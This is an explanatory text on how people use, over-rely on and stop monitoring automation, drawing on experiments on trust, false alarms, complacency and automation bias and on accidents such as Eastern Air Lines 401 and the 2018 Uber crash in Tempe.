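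If force on the control column disconnects the autopilot, the pilot can take control without first diagnosing the conflict. This is a major advantage over a switch, and the NTSB wanted disconnection by force to work at every altitude and in every mode. But a pilot can also press the column by accident, and if the crew doesn't notice that the autopilot has disconnected, nobody is flying the plane. The disconnection therefore needs an unmistakable signal.

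Comparing two sensors has a similar drawback. When they disagree, the software can't determine which one is right, so MCAS stays off even if the angle of attack really is too high, and the pilots must lower the nose themselves. This drawback is worth accepting for MCAS because pilots can lower the nose with the column, whereas the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews could not hold the nose up against the original design. It would be harder to accept for a function that does something pilots can't do themselves in time.

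## Use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation

Boeing's designers had to guess how pilots would respond to MCAS, and they guessed wrong. Most designers of automation similarly can't be sure how much people will rely on it or when users will step in. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley proposed the terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse for what can happen, and later researchers adopted them.

| Term | Meaning | Causes or effects they name |
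|---|---|---|
| Use | Operators choose to switch automation on or off | Trust, mental workload and risk influence the choice |
| Misuse | Operators rely on automation too much | They miss its failures or make biased decisions |
| Disuse | Operators neglect or underuse automation | False alarms are a common cause |
| Abuse | Designers automate functions, and managers introduce them, without due regard for human performance | The operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation |

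Of the four, only abuse concerns designers and managers instead of operators, and it can promote both misuse and disuse. The evidence for misuse comes largely from experiments in which people failed to notice automation faults or followed bad automated advice.

### What makes people switch automation on

People tend to use automation they trust. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of air traffic control, describes an experiment by Muir in which people ran a simulated soft-drink factory. Those who trusted an automated aid more also used it more.

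Lee and Moray extended this work with a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, which *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes in more detail. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of three subsystems by hand or automatically, and one subsystem failed periodically in either mode. After each session, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual skill.

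Participants generally chose automation if they trusted it more than themselves, and manual control if they didn't. An expert may therefore switch off automation they consider quite good, and a beginner may rely on automation they consider poor. Better automation won't attract operators who still think they can do better by hand, whether or not they are right.

Participants differed greatly in whether they favoured manual control or automation, and they rarely changed a subsystem's mode within a session, even after a failure. Muir had predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly. The comparison between trust and self-confidence may therefore explain people's habits better than it explains their choices from minute to minute.

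Riley also found that college students and pilots were no slower to turn automation on after it had failed, and that they kept relying on it while it was failing. Yet students favoured manual control when it was clearly not the best strategy. The National Research Council suggests that occasional failures may not deter people from using automation that is usually reliable. How easily people can detect a fault and switch the automation off may also matter.

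The evidence on whether workload leads people to use automation is mixed. Pilots who flew an Airbus A320 simulator for Riley and colleagues named workload and urgency as the two most important factors in choosing automation. But in laboratory experiments, neither pilots nor other participants chose automation much more often when the task became harder. Perhaps workload has to stay high for some time before people change what they do. Automation can also take effort to set up, which makes it least attractive when people are busiest. A late change of runway, for example, may require pilots to reprogram the flight management system during the final approach.

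Riley suggested that risk also affects how people weigh trust against self-confidence, and drew a diagram of the influences on automation use. Experiments support some of the links in the diagram, and the rest are conjectures. Parasuraman and Riley say that interactions between the factors and large individual differences make automation use hard to predict.

### Trusting the right function at the right time

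People's trust in automation does not always match their use of it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on that intention. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, so failure to use automation does not necessarily indicate distrust.

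Lee and See also distinguish between the calibration of trust, which is how well it matches the automation's capability, and its resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a lane-centring system copes with 99% of bends on motorways but only 71% on country roads, and a driver expects it to cope with 85% everywhere. If the driver meets as many bends on one as on the other, that expectation is correct on average. But the driver will trust the system too little on the motorway and too much on the country road, and so may both disuse and misuse it in one journey.

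Functional specificity is the degree to which people distinguish among a system's different functions and modes. The pilot of the MD-88 that climbed through its target altitude could reasonably trust the autopilot as a whole, but needed to know the state of one function. Raising or lowering pilots' general trust in autopilots would not have helped.

### False alarms and disuse

An alarm can be very good at detecting danger and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds, if the danger is rare. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and an alarm detects 99% of hazards but also sounds in 5% of harmless cases. In 100,000 cases:

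- There are 100 hazards, and the alarm detects 99 of them.
- There are 99,900 harmless cases, and the alarm sounds in 4,995 of them.
- The alarm therefore sounds 5,094 times, and 99 of those alarms, or about 2%, are true.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common the hazard is (its base rate), as the next table shows for an alarm that detects 99% of hazards.

| Base rate of the hazard | True alarms if 5% of harmless cases trigger it | True alarms if 0.1% of harmless cases trigger it |
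|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9% |

An operator who hears 50 false alarms for every true one may well start to ignore the alarm or turn it off. Parasuraman and Riley say this often happens because designers don't consider the base rate when they decide how sensitive to make an alarm. Operators may also respond more slowly. Getty and colleagues had people respond to a visual alert while doing a tracking task, with bonuses for doing both well. As the share of true alerts fell from 75% to 25%, people responded more slowly to the true ones.

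Ignoring an alarm that is usually false can be reasonable. If 2% of alarms are true, responding to each one is worthwhile only if the harm prevented when an alarm is true is more than about 50 times as great as the effort and risk of each response. Checking an instrument after a collision warning easily meets that condition, but a steep evasive manoeuvre may not, because it carries risks of its own.

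Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which an alarm sounds, but the alarm will then miss more hazards. In an example from the National Research Council, an alarm detects 99.9% of hazards and sounds in 5.94% of harmless cases. If 1 in 1,000 cases is hazardous, only about 1 in 60 of its alarms is true. Under the same statistical model, raising the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless cases trigger the alarm would make about half of its alarms true, but it would miss about 6% of hazards instead of 0.1%. Only better sensors or better software could reduce both kinds of error.

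This trade-off affected a DC-9 flight at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994. Designers had made the aircraft's wind shear warning less sensitive while the flaps were moving, to reduce nuisance alarms that could lead pilots to ignore it. As a result, the warning did not sound when the aircraft encountered a severe microburst, a powerful downdraught.

Removing every false alarm may not be ideal. Farber and Paley point out that a driver may have only one or two serious rear-end collisions in a lifetime. If a collision warning never sounded falsely, the driver might hear it for the first time just before a crash and not respond promptly. They suggest that the warning should also sound in some situations the driver would probably handle anyway. A graded warning could do this by distinguishing a possible collision from a likely one.

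Telling people what to expect may also help. The National Research Council recommends telling operators that false alarms are inevitable when the hazard is rare. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, Bliss and colleagues found that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness made people less inclined to ignore it. This works only if the alarm is fairly trustworthy. Telling operators that 98% of alarms are false could have the opposite effect.

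The same arithmetic applies to software that acts instead of sounding an alarm. If a car that steers away from hazards detected 99% of them and had a 5% false alarm rate, and hazards had a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% of its interventions would be unnecessary. A driver who resisted them would usually be right, but could die by resisting out of habit when the hazard was real.

### What automation leaves for people to do

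Operators don't choose which parts of their job to automate. The National Research Council describes a typical sequence in which an accident reveals a human error, and engineers automate the function that the person performed badly. They concentrate on whether the hardware and software can perform the function, and give little thought to how the operator will use the automation. This often cuts costs and eliminates some errors, but it can create new ones.

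The operator is often left to watch the automation and step in when something goes wrong. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) examines this problem in air defence for the US Army Research Laboratory. It cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point that engineers install an automatic controller because it can presumably do the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working correctly. Checking requires considerable expertise and suitable displays, but the person gets less practice at the job itself.

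In the two Gulf wars, operators monitored Patriot missile batteries that engaged ballistic missiles fully automatically. The batteries succeeded against those missiles but also fired on their own side, particularly in the second war, because radar detections were misclassified. These incidents show that a person monitoring a machine may not catch its errors. But since the immediate problem was misclassification, they don't show how much the operators' role was to blame.

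Hawley and colleagues argue that automation moves human error to a higher level instead of eliminating it. A wrong instruction to an automated system may set off a long series of wrong actions, rather than the single bad turn caused by poor steering. In their view, the worst case for both training and performance is a complex system that leaves its operator without a coherent job. They recommend examining the operator's remaining tasks as a whole, early enough to change the design.

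There is only limited evidence that automation causes operators to lose their manual skills. United Airlines noticed that first officers from the highly automated DC-10 failed more often than expected when they trained as captains on the less automated Boeing 727. It advised later candidates to practise flying by hand, and fewer failed. But these pilots were changing both aircraft and rank, so automation may not have been the only cause. In 1997, the National Research Council knew of no objective evidence that prolonged use of automation made pilots or controllers worse at manual work, although both groups reported temporary losses of skill.

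When managers require people to use automation they don't trust, operators may find ways to disable it, even where the rules forbid this. Some designs also make it hard to opt out. To override certain functions on the A320, pilots had to disable substantial parts of the flight control or flight management systems they normally used.

By Parasuraman and Riley's definition, making automation hard to override is abuse only if the designers did not give due regard to how this would affect pilots. The A320's flight envelope protection keeps the aircraft within hard limits, which pilots can exceed only by switching off certain flight control computers. The limits on the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 are soft, so pilots can override them. A hard limit prevents a fight for control by denying the pilot authority, and whether this helps or harms depends on whether the pilot or the limit is wrong.

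Automation can also change the job of someone who never operates it. The collision avoidance system TCAS warns pilots of nearby aircraft and recommends how to avoid them. Pilots following its advice have sometimes changed altitude sharply without immediately telling air traffic controllers, who are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The controllers rightly felt that they had lost some of their authority to a device in the cockpit.

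### Judging reliance without hindsight

Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse and disuse by what a rational decision-maker would do. Misuse is relying on an automated aid when ignoring it would bring greater gains or smaller losses, and disuse is ignoring an aid when relying on it would be better. If these are expected gains and losses, someone who follows an aid that is right 90% of the time has not misused it merely because it was wrong once, provided that they could be expected to do worse alone. This test is fairer than judging by the outcome, because any reliance on automation that failed can look like misuse after an accident.

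In their experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues instead measured misuse by participants' error rate when a computer program was wrong, and disuse by their error rate when it was right. Participants looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before responding, they saw the program's answer, which was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Their error rate was 0.27 when the program was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people misused the program more than they disused it, however reliable it was.

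That conclusion doesn't follow if misuse means relying on the program more than is rational. Someone who always followed the 90% program would get the worst possible score for misuse, even if they would have made far more errors without it. A rough calculation that treats the two rates as plain frequencies shows how much this matters.

| Per 1,000 photographs | Program right 60% of the time | Program right 90% of the time |
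|---|---|---|
| Participant's errors when the program is wrong | 108 | 27 |
| Participant's errors when the program is right | 78 | 117 |
| Participant's errors in total | 186 | 144 |
| Errors from always following the program | 400 | 100 |

With the better program, most errors would come from rejecting correct advice, and participants would have done better to follow its advice blindly. The figures are approximate because the two rates are averages across the groups and come from a statistical measure of how well people discriminated, not from simple counts. Still, people who used a good aid in this way would have benefited from trusting it more.

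In related experiments, participants saw the program's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they decided whether to be paid for the program's answers or their own in ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Among those who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. Almost a quarter of participants in one experiment explained that they trusted the program less than themselves.

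Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to when people saw the advice. Seeing it first may encourage people to adopt it without much thought. But the experiments also measured different behaviour, since one recorded answers to individual photographs and the other recorded a single choice about payment. Participants also had at most five dollars in coupons at stake, so some may have been willing to give up a little money to rely on their own judgment.

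*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) instead distinguishes three kinds of mistake in how people decide whether to use automation. They may not realise they can choose between automation and manual control, may misjudge how well each would work, or may knowingly choose the worse option. The students who chose their own answers made the second mistake if they didn't believe the figures, and the third if they did.

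These distinctions make it possible to judge a decision separately from its outcome. But applying them requires evidence of what the person knew and how reliable both the automation and the person were in that situation. Investigators of rare accidents seldom have all of this evidence. The outcome at Nagoya, for example, can't show by itself how much the crew should have relied on the autopilot.

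### From reliance to control conflict

Parasuraman and Riley classify how people rely on automation, but they don't model a machine that takes or releases control on its own. Applying their terms to fights over control and mutual ceding of control is therefore an interpretation.

Misuse can account for the human's part in a mutual ceding of control. A driver may stop paying attention because the car is steering, but this leaves nobody in control only if the car also stops steering. A human can also cede control without misusing the automation. The MD-88 pilot, for example, had good reason to expect the autopilot to level off.

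Disuse can appear as needless overriding. Some of the Birmingham operators' mode switches may have been disuse, but those who took control back to read a hazard sign had a good reason. Counting overrides can't measure disuse unless someone also judges which ones were warranted. Disuse can also leave a hazard unnoticed instead of causing a fight over control, as when a crew has silenced the only alarm that would have warned them.

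Abuse of automation can lead to both fights over control and mutual ceding of control. Boeing's assumptions about pilots contributed to the fights between crews and automation over the 737 MAX's stabiliser. When the Ethiopian Airlines crew cut power to the stabiliser to end their fight, neither they nor the automation could move it.

The scheme of use, misuse, disuse and abuse needs matching categories for software that takes or releases control, because such software, like a person, can leave too much or too little to its partner.

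| | Software leaves too much to the human | Software leaves too little to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human leaves too much to the software (misuse) | Neither acts: mutual ceding of control | The software acts alone, even when it is wrong |
| Human leaves too little to the software (disuse) | The human acts alone, even when struggling | Both act: a fight for control if their goals differ |

Training that persuades people to rely more on automation moves them from disuse towards misuse. If the software takes over too readily, this training may end the fighting over control, but it also removes a check on the software's mistakes. If the software hands over control too readily, the same training could leave neither the person nor the software acting.

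## Why people stop monitoring a machine they rely on

A person can leave control to a machine without deciding to. Other work may draw their attention away, or their alertness may fade while they wait for a failure that rarely comes. They may accept the machine's advice instead of checking for themselves, or check with less effort because a partner seems to be checking too. Any of these can lead the person to miss the same failure, so telling them apart takes a carefully designed experiment.

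| Process | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Attention moves to other tasks | People miss failures when they are busy but catch them when monitoring is their only job |
| Vigilance declines | Detection gets worse over time even when monitoring is the only job |
| Advice replaces the person's own check | People follow wrong advice although the correct information is in front of them |
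| Effort falls because a partner is checking | People find fewer faults after a partner's inspection than when they work alone |

In research on automation, complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and the term usually refers to the first process. Automation bias, the third process, is a tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information.

### Busy people and steady automation

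*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

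After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. The constant group included people with poor automation, so consistent reliability may affect monitoring as much as the automation's quality does.

People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whatever the automation's reliability. Monitoring probably suffered when they had other tasks because tracking and fuel management kept requiring a response, while the automated task seemed to need none. Boredom can't explain the pattern, because the people who only monitored should have been the most bored.

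Evidence from driving is less clear. Some studies have found that drivers look away from the road much more when partial automation is on, but Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the findings on both glances and workload as mixed. Drivers also have fewer tasks competing for their attention than the participants in the flight simulation did, unless they add their own, such as using a phone.

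### Watching for something rare

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare signals, and its decline over time is called the vigilance decrement. In typical laboratory tasks, only 2% to 5% of events are signals, according to Grier (2003), and in real work the share may be lower. Grier argues that sustained watching takes effort, although researchers traditionally regarded such tasks as tedious but undemanding. If so, people told to "stay alert" have to work continuously, and they can't keep that up indefinitely even if they are willing.

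Parasuraman and colleagues' single-task result shows that people can monitor well for half an hour, but that is a mild test compared with everyday use, where a reliable autopilot or lane-centring system may go months without a failure and no experimenter is present.

### Letting advice replace the check

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

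In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment that measured both, part of a research programme with the NASA psychologist Kathleen Mosier. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed a point on the map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

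The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave correct advice on 88, no advice on six and wrong advice on six. The next table shows the average number of correct responses. Some of the figures were calculated by subtraction from the averages Skitka reports.

| What the aid did, or would have done | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
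| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for people without it. They followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. They still did better overall, because they gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on events where the aid failed. The aid therefore does more harm than good only if an error caused by its failure is at least 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary error, which it easily could be in a cockpit.

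Participants estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when by Skitka's count it was right 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain their errors very well. Their sense of responsibility predicted the errors better. The more they felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map, the more often they followed wrong advice (a correlation of 0.66) and missed events it didn't announce (0.44). But they answered the questions about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

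*Bias in the Loop*, a much larger experiment on checking the output of AI, avoids that problem. Some of its 2,784 participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. All of them then saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, along with values that an AI had extracted, and either accepted each value or flagged it as incorrect. The task isolates the commission error because the correct figure is on the screen, so anyone who accepts a wrong value has either not compared the two or not compared them properly.

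Commission and omission errors may also depend differently on the mistakes an aid has made. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an aid raises an alarm, from reliance, holding back when it is silent. Too much compliance produces commission errors, and too much reliance produces omission errors. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) write in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that earlier research indicates an aid's misses and false alarms affect compliance and reliance unequally, but the reason is unclear. They designed an experiment on avoiding drone collisions to find out whether people simply notice one kind of aid error more easily or whether trust is responsible.

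### Inspecting after a robot

People often put less effort into a task they share with others, which psychologists call social loafing. Social loafing can defeat the purpose of a double check. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people checked the quality of chemical products after a human colleague who made almost no mistakes. Over time they checked less often and missed more defects than people who did the whole check alone.

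Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether a robot colleague has the same effect. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except inside a small window that moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long. About half of the students believed that an industrial robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw its red marks around the defects. The others worked alone and saw no marks.

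The robot marked every defect for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter. People who worked after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five, compared with 4.23 for people who worked alone.

Both groups had uncovered roughly 90% of each board and had spent about the same time on it. They also rated their own effort and responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with a robot partner kept searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They cite an earlier experiment in which most pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the active mode was wrong for the situation. If this is right, a system that tracks whether people look at the relevant information will sometimes wrongly record that they have checked it.

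The finding is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The groups had also practiced different tasks. By the last quarter, the students who worked alone had spent three blocks searching for unmarked defects, while the others had been looking at defects that somebody had already circled. The second group may have been less skilled at searching rather than less engaged. A test in which both groups practiced on unmarked boards could separate the two explanations.

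In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags alone, with a human or with a robot. Output didn't differ between the three conditions, although people working with a robot tended to report the least effort. Social loafing with machines is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, and much weaker than the evidence for automation bias.

### How often should anyone check?

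Constantly checking a machine that almost never fails wastes attention. The researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this point to object to the whole idea of complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator who divides attention sensibly will check a reliable machine only occasionally, and so will miss some failures.

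A simple model makes the argument concrete. Suppose that each check costs *c*, that failures occur λ times per hour, and that an unnoticed failure does harm at a rate of *k* per hour. Someone who checks every *T* hours notices a failure *T*/2 hours late on average, so the expected cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2

and the cheapest interval between checks is

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*k*)

The next table uses invented values, with *c* = 1 and *k* = 500.

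| One failure every | Best interval between checks | Average delay in noticing | Harm per failure | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 500 | 1 |

In the model, a machine that fails a hundredth as often should be checked a tenth as often, and each failure then does ten times as much damage. This is the reliability paradox, and it arises even when the operator is neither lazy nor too trusting. The operator is still better off with the more reliable machine, because the combined burden of checking and damage falls by nine-tenths. But an investigator who sees only the one bad failure will find that the operator hadn't looked at the machine for an hour.

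The same defence can apply to missed signals in experiments. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge left the red zone by itself after ten seconds, so anyone who looked at it every 30 seconds would miss about two-thirds of these events.

Parasuraman and Manzey answered the objection in a 2010 review. They accepted that a missed failure alone does not show complacency, and defined complacency as monitoring that falls below some standard and visibly affects performance. Under this definition, the experimenter has to say what adequate monitoring would have been.

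*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies a standard of that kind for a simulated flight with one automated task. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Under its assumptions, unlike those of the simple model above, the best strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation received a higher penalty. This supports the charge of complacency only if the model's penalties resemble those the participants faced. People who thought the tracking task mattered most may have been pursuing a different goal efficiently.

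Comparing people who use an aid with people who have no automation is a weaker standard. Skitka's results show that the aid caused people to miss events, but not that they were foolish to rely on it, since their total scores went up. Commission errors are harder to defend, because when an aid indicates that a gauge is in the red zone, the person knows exactly when and where to look and can check it with one glance.

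### More automation, worse failures

Failures can also be harder to handle when automation does more of the task. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when the machine takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or does more within one stage.

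Wickens and colleagues found support for the effect in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and correlated the ranks with how people performed.

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
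| Awareness of what the system was doing | −0.29 | 11 |

The harm seemed greatest when automation went from informing people to choosing actions for them. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between this shift and manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure is tentative because only two of the six measured such performance. The effect still has a reasonable explanation. People who must choose the action have to keep track of the situation, so they have less to catch up on when the machine stops.

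Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. Their awareness of the situation improved as the degree of automation rose, and neither workload nor performance during failures changed as predicted. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted that experiments can predict performance in complex systems, which they considered different in kind from simple ones.

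Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the computer support itself is wrong or disappears. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed while the support kept working. Support that helps crews manage faults should help with a faulty valve, and more support may well help more. They also objected that the awareness measure captured whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than whether they knew the current readings. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have been too small to detect a difference. When the operators rated how far out of the loop the automation had left them, their answers did fit the prediction.

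The point about the valve is persuasive, so the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about failed automation. But there is still no evidence that experts in complex work suffer from the effect, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the question remains open. Licensed crews train for faults, work in teams and have procedures to fall back on, and any of these could reduce the effect.

### What training, accountability and manual control achieved

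Skitka's second experiment tested four remedies at once on 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Everyone had an aid that failed to flag six events and gave wrong advice on six others. Some participants learned that they could verify the aid's advice, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every piece of advice.

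| Training | Wrong advice followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify the advice | 3.84 |
| You must verify the advice | 3.31 |
| You must verify it, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a reliable difference, and the group that received it still followed wrong advice 43% of the time. The "Verify" prompt had no effect. Adding a second person had no effect either, but the co-pilots were also busy with multiplication problems, and each member of a pair may have left the checking to the other.

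Nothing reduced the number of missed events, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The difference makes sense, because trained people can check advice when they receive it, but have no prompt to check when the aid is silent. To catch what the aid has missed, they must keep looking at everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to save them. Training may therefore do more for people who review an AI's answers than for people who have to notice what it left out.

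Accountability has a similarly mixed record. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. This doesn't show that an airline can produce the feeling, since careful pilots may be more inclined both to check and to feel responsible. Pilots also tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely reports having checked the instruments may therefore be wrong, so an organization can't hold people accountable for monitoring by asking whether they did it.

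Briefly giving the task back to the person looks more promising. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people again flew a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines, and they again detected few of its failures. Midway through, some of them monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, this group detected significantly more of its failures than people whose automation had never paused.

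Manual control gives people a reason to look at the engines, which an instruction to be careful does not. It also interrupts the automation's constant performance, which made people complacent in the 1993 experiment. But it adds to the workload, so it has to come at a quiet moment, and every manual period adds two handovers, either of which can go wrong.

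## When the machine stops controlling and the human does not start

When a person has stopped watching, the machine can leave nobody in control in several ways. In a silent disengagement, a function switches off with a signal too faint for the person to notice. A take-over request, the machine's signal that the human must resume control, can come too late to act on. Designers may also disable or restrict a function because they expect a human to perform it, so the machine does little about a danger its sensors have already detected.

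### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people on board was about to land at Miami when the light that shows the nose wheel is down did not come on. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the crew climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades to deal with the problem. The captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. Both pilots then turned to the light, whose lens had jammed, while the second officer went below to look at the wheel.

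A pilot could release the autopilot's altitude hold by pushing or pulling on the control wheel with a force of 15 or 20 pounds (7 or 9 kilograms), depending on which of two computers was in use. The rest of the autopilot stayed on, keeping the nose at a constant angle and following the selected heading, and the engagement lever didn't move. The only direct signs of the change were that one light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two panels.

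| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 368 s | The captain orders the autopilot on |
| 288 s | A slight downward jolt; from here on, the autopilot isn't holding altitude |
| 160 s | The first of several reductions in engine power; the final descent begins |
| 94 s | A half-second chime signals a deviation of 250 feet; nobody mentions it |
| 32 s | A controller whose radar has just shown 900 feet asks how things are going |
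| 7 s | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |

The NTSB thought the captain might have pressed on the control wheel while turning to speak to the second officer. It also concluded that one or both pilots had probably reduced power on purpose, because the aircraft was flying too fast. With altitude hold on, the autopilot would have adjusted the pitch to stay at 2,000 feet, but it was only holding the nose at a constant angle, so the aircraft descended when power was reduced. The crash killed 101 people, including two who later died of their injuries.

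The official probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments. The altimeters showed the descent throughout, but the captain had not made either pilot responsible for watching them. The crew were also less likely to notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude, because it still turned the aircraft when they selected a new heading. Eastern's procedures didn't allow crews to fly in the mode the autopilot had dropped into, so the pilots had little experience of how small a force could change the aircraft's path.

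The two computers were mismatched, so a push of between 15 and 20 pounds could release altitude hold while the first officer's panel still showed "ALT". The NTSB believed the crew had engaged the autopilot that needed 20 pounds, so it ruled out the mismatch as a critical factor.

The remedy adopted after Nagoya, letting force on the column disconnect the autopilot, carries the risk that a pilot will disconnect it by accident. Eastern 401 is a real example of that risk if the captain did press the wheel by accident.

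### Tempe, 2018

An Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene in emergencies. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and a camera pointed at the operator.

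| Seconds before impact | Speed | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object partly in the lane; the system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
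| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle in the vehicle's path; a one-second delay begins, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected the pedestrian 4.4 seconds before it recognized an emergency. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating someone walking steadily across the road as a new object. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

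Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it was worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

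These limits probably mattered at least as much as the delay. The vehicle covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking at once but increased the braking only as fast as permitted, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from the start would have cut the speed to about 18 mph.

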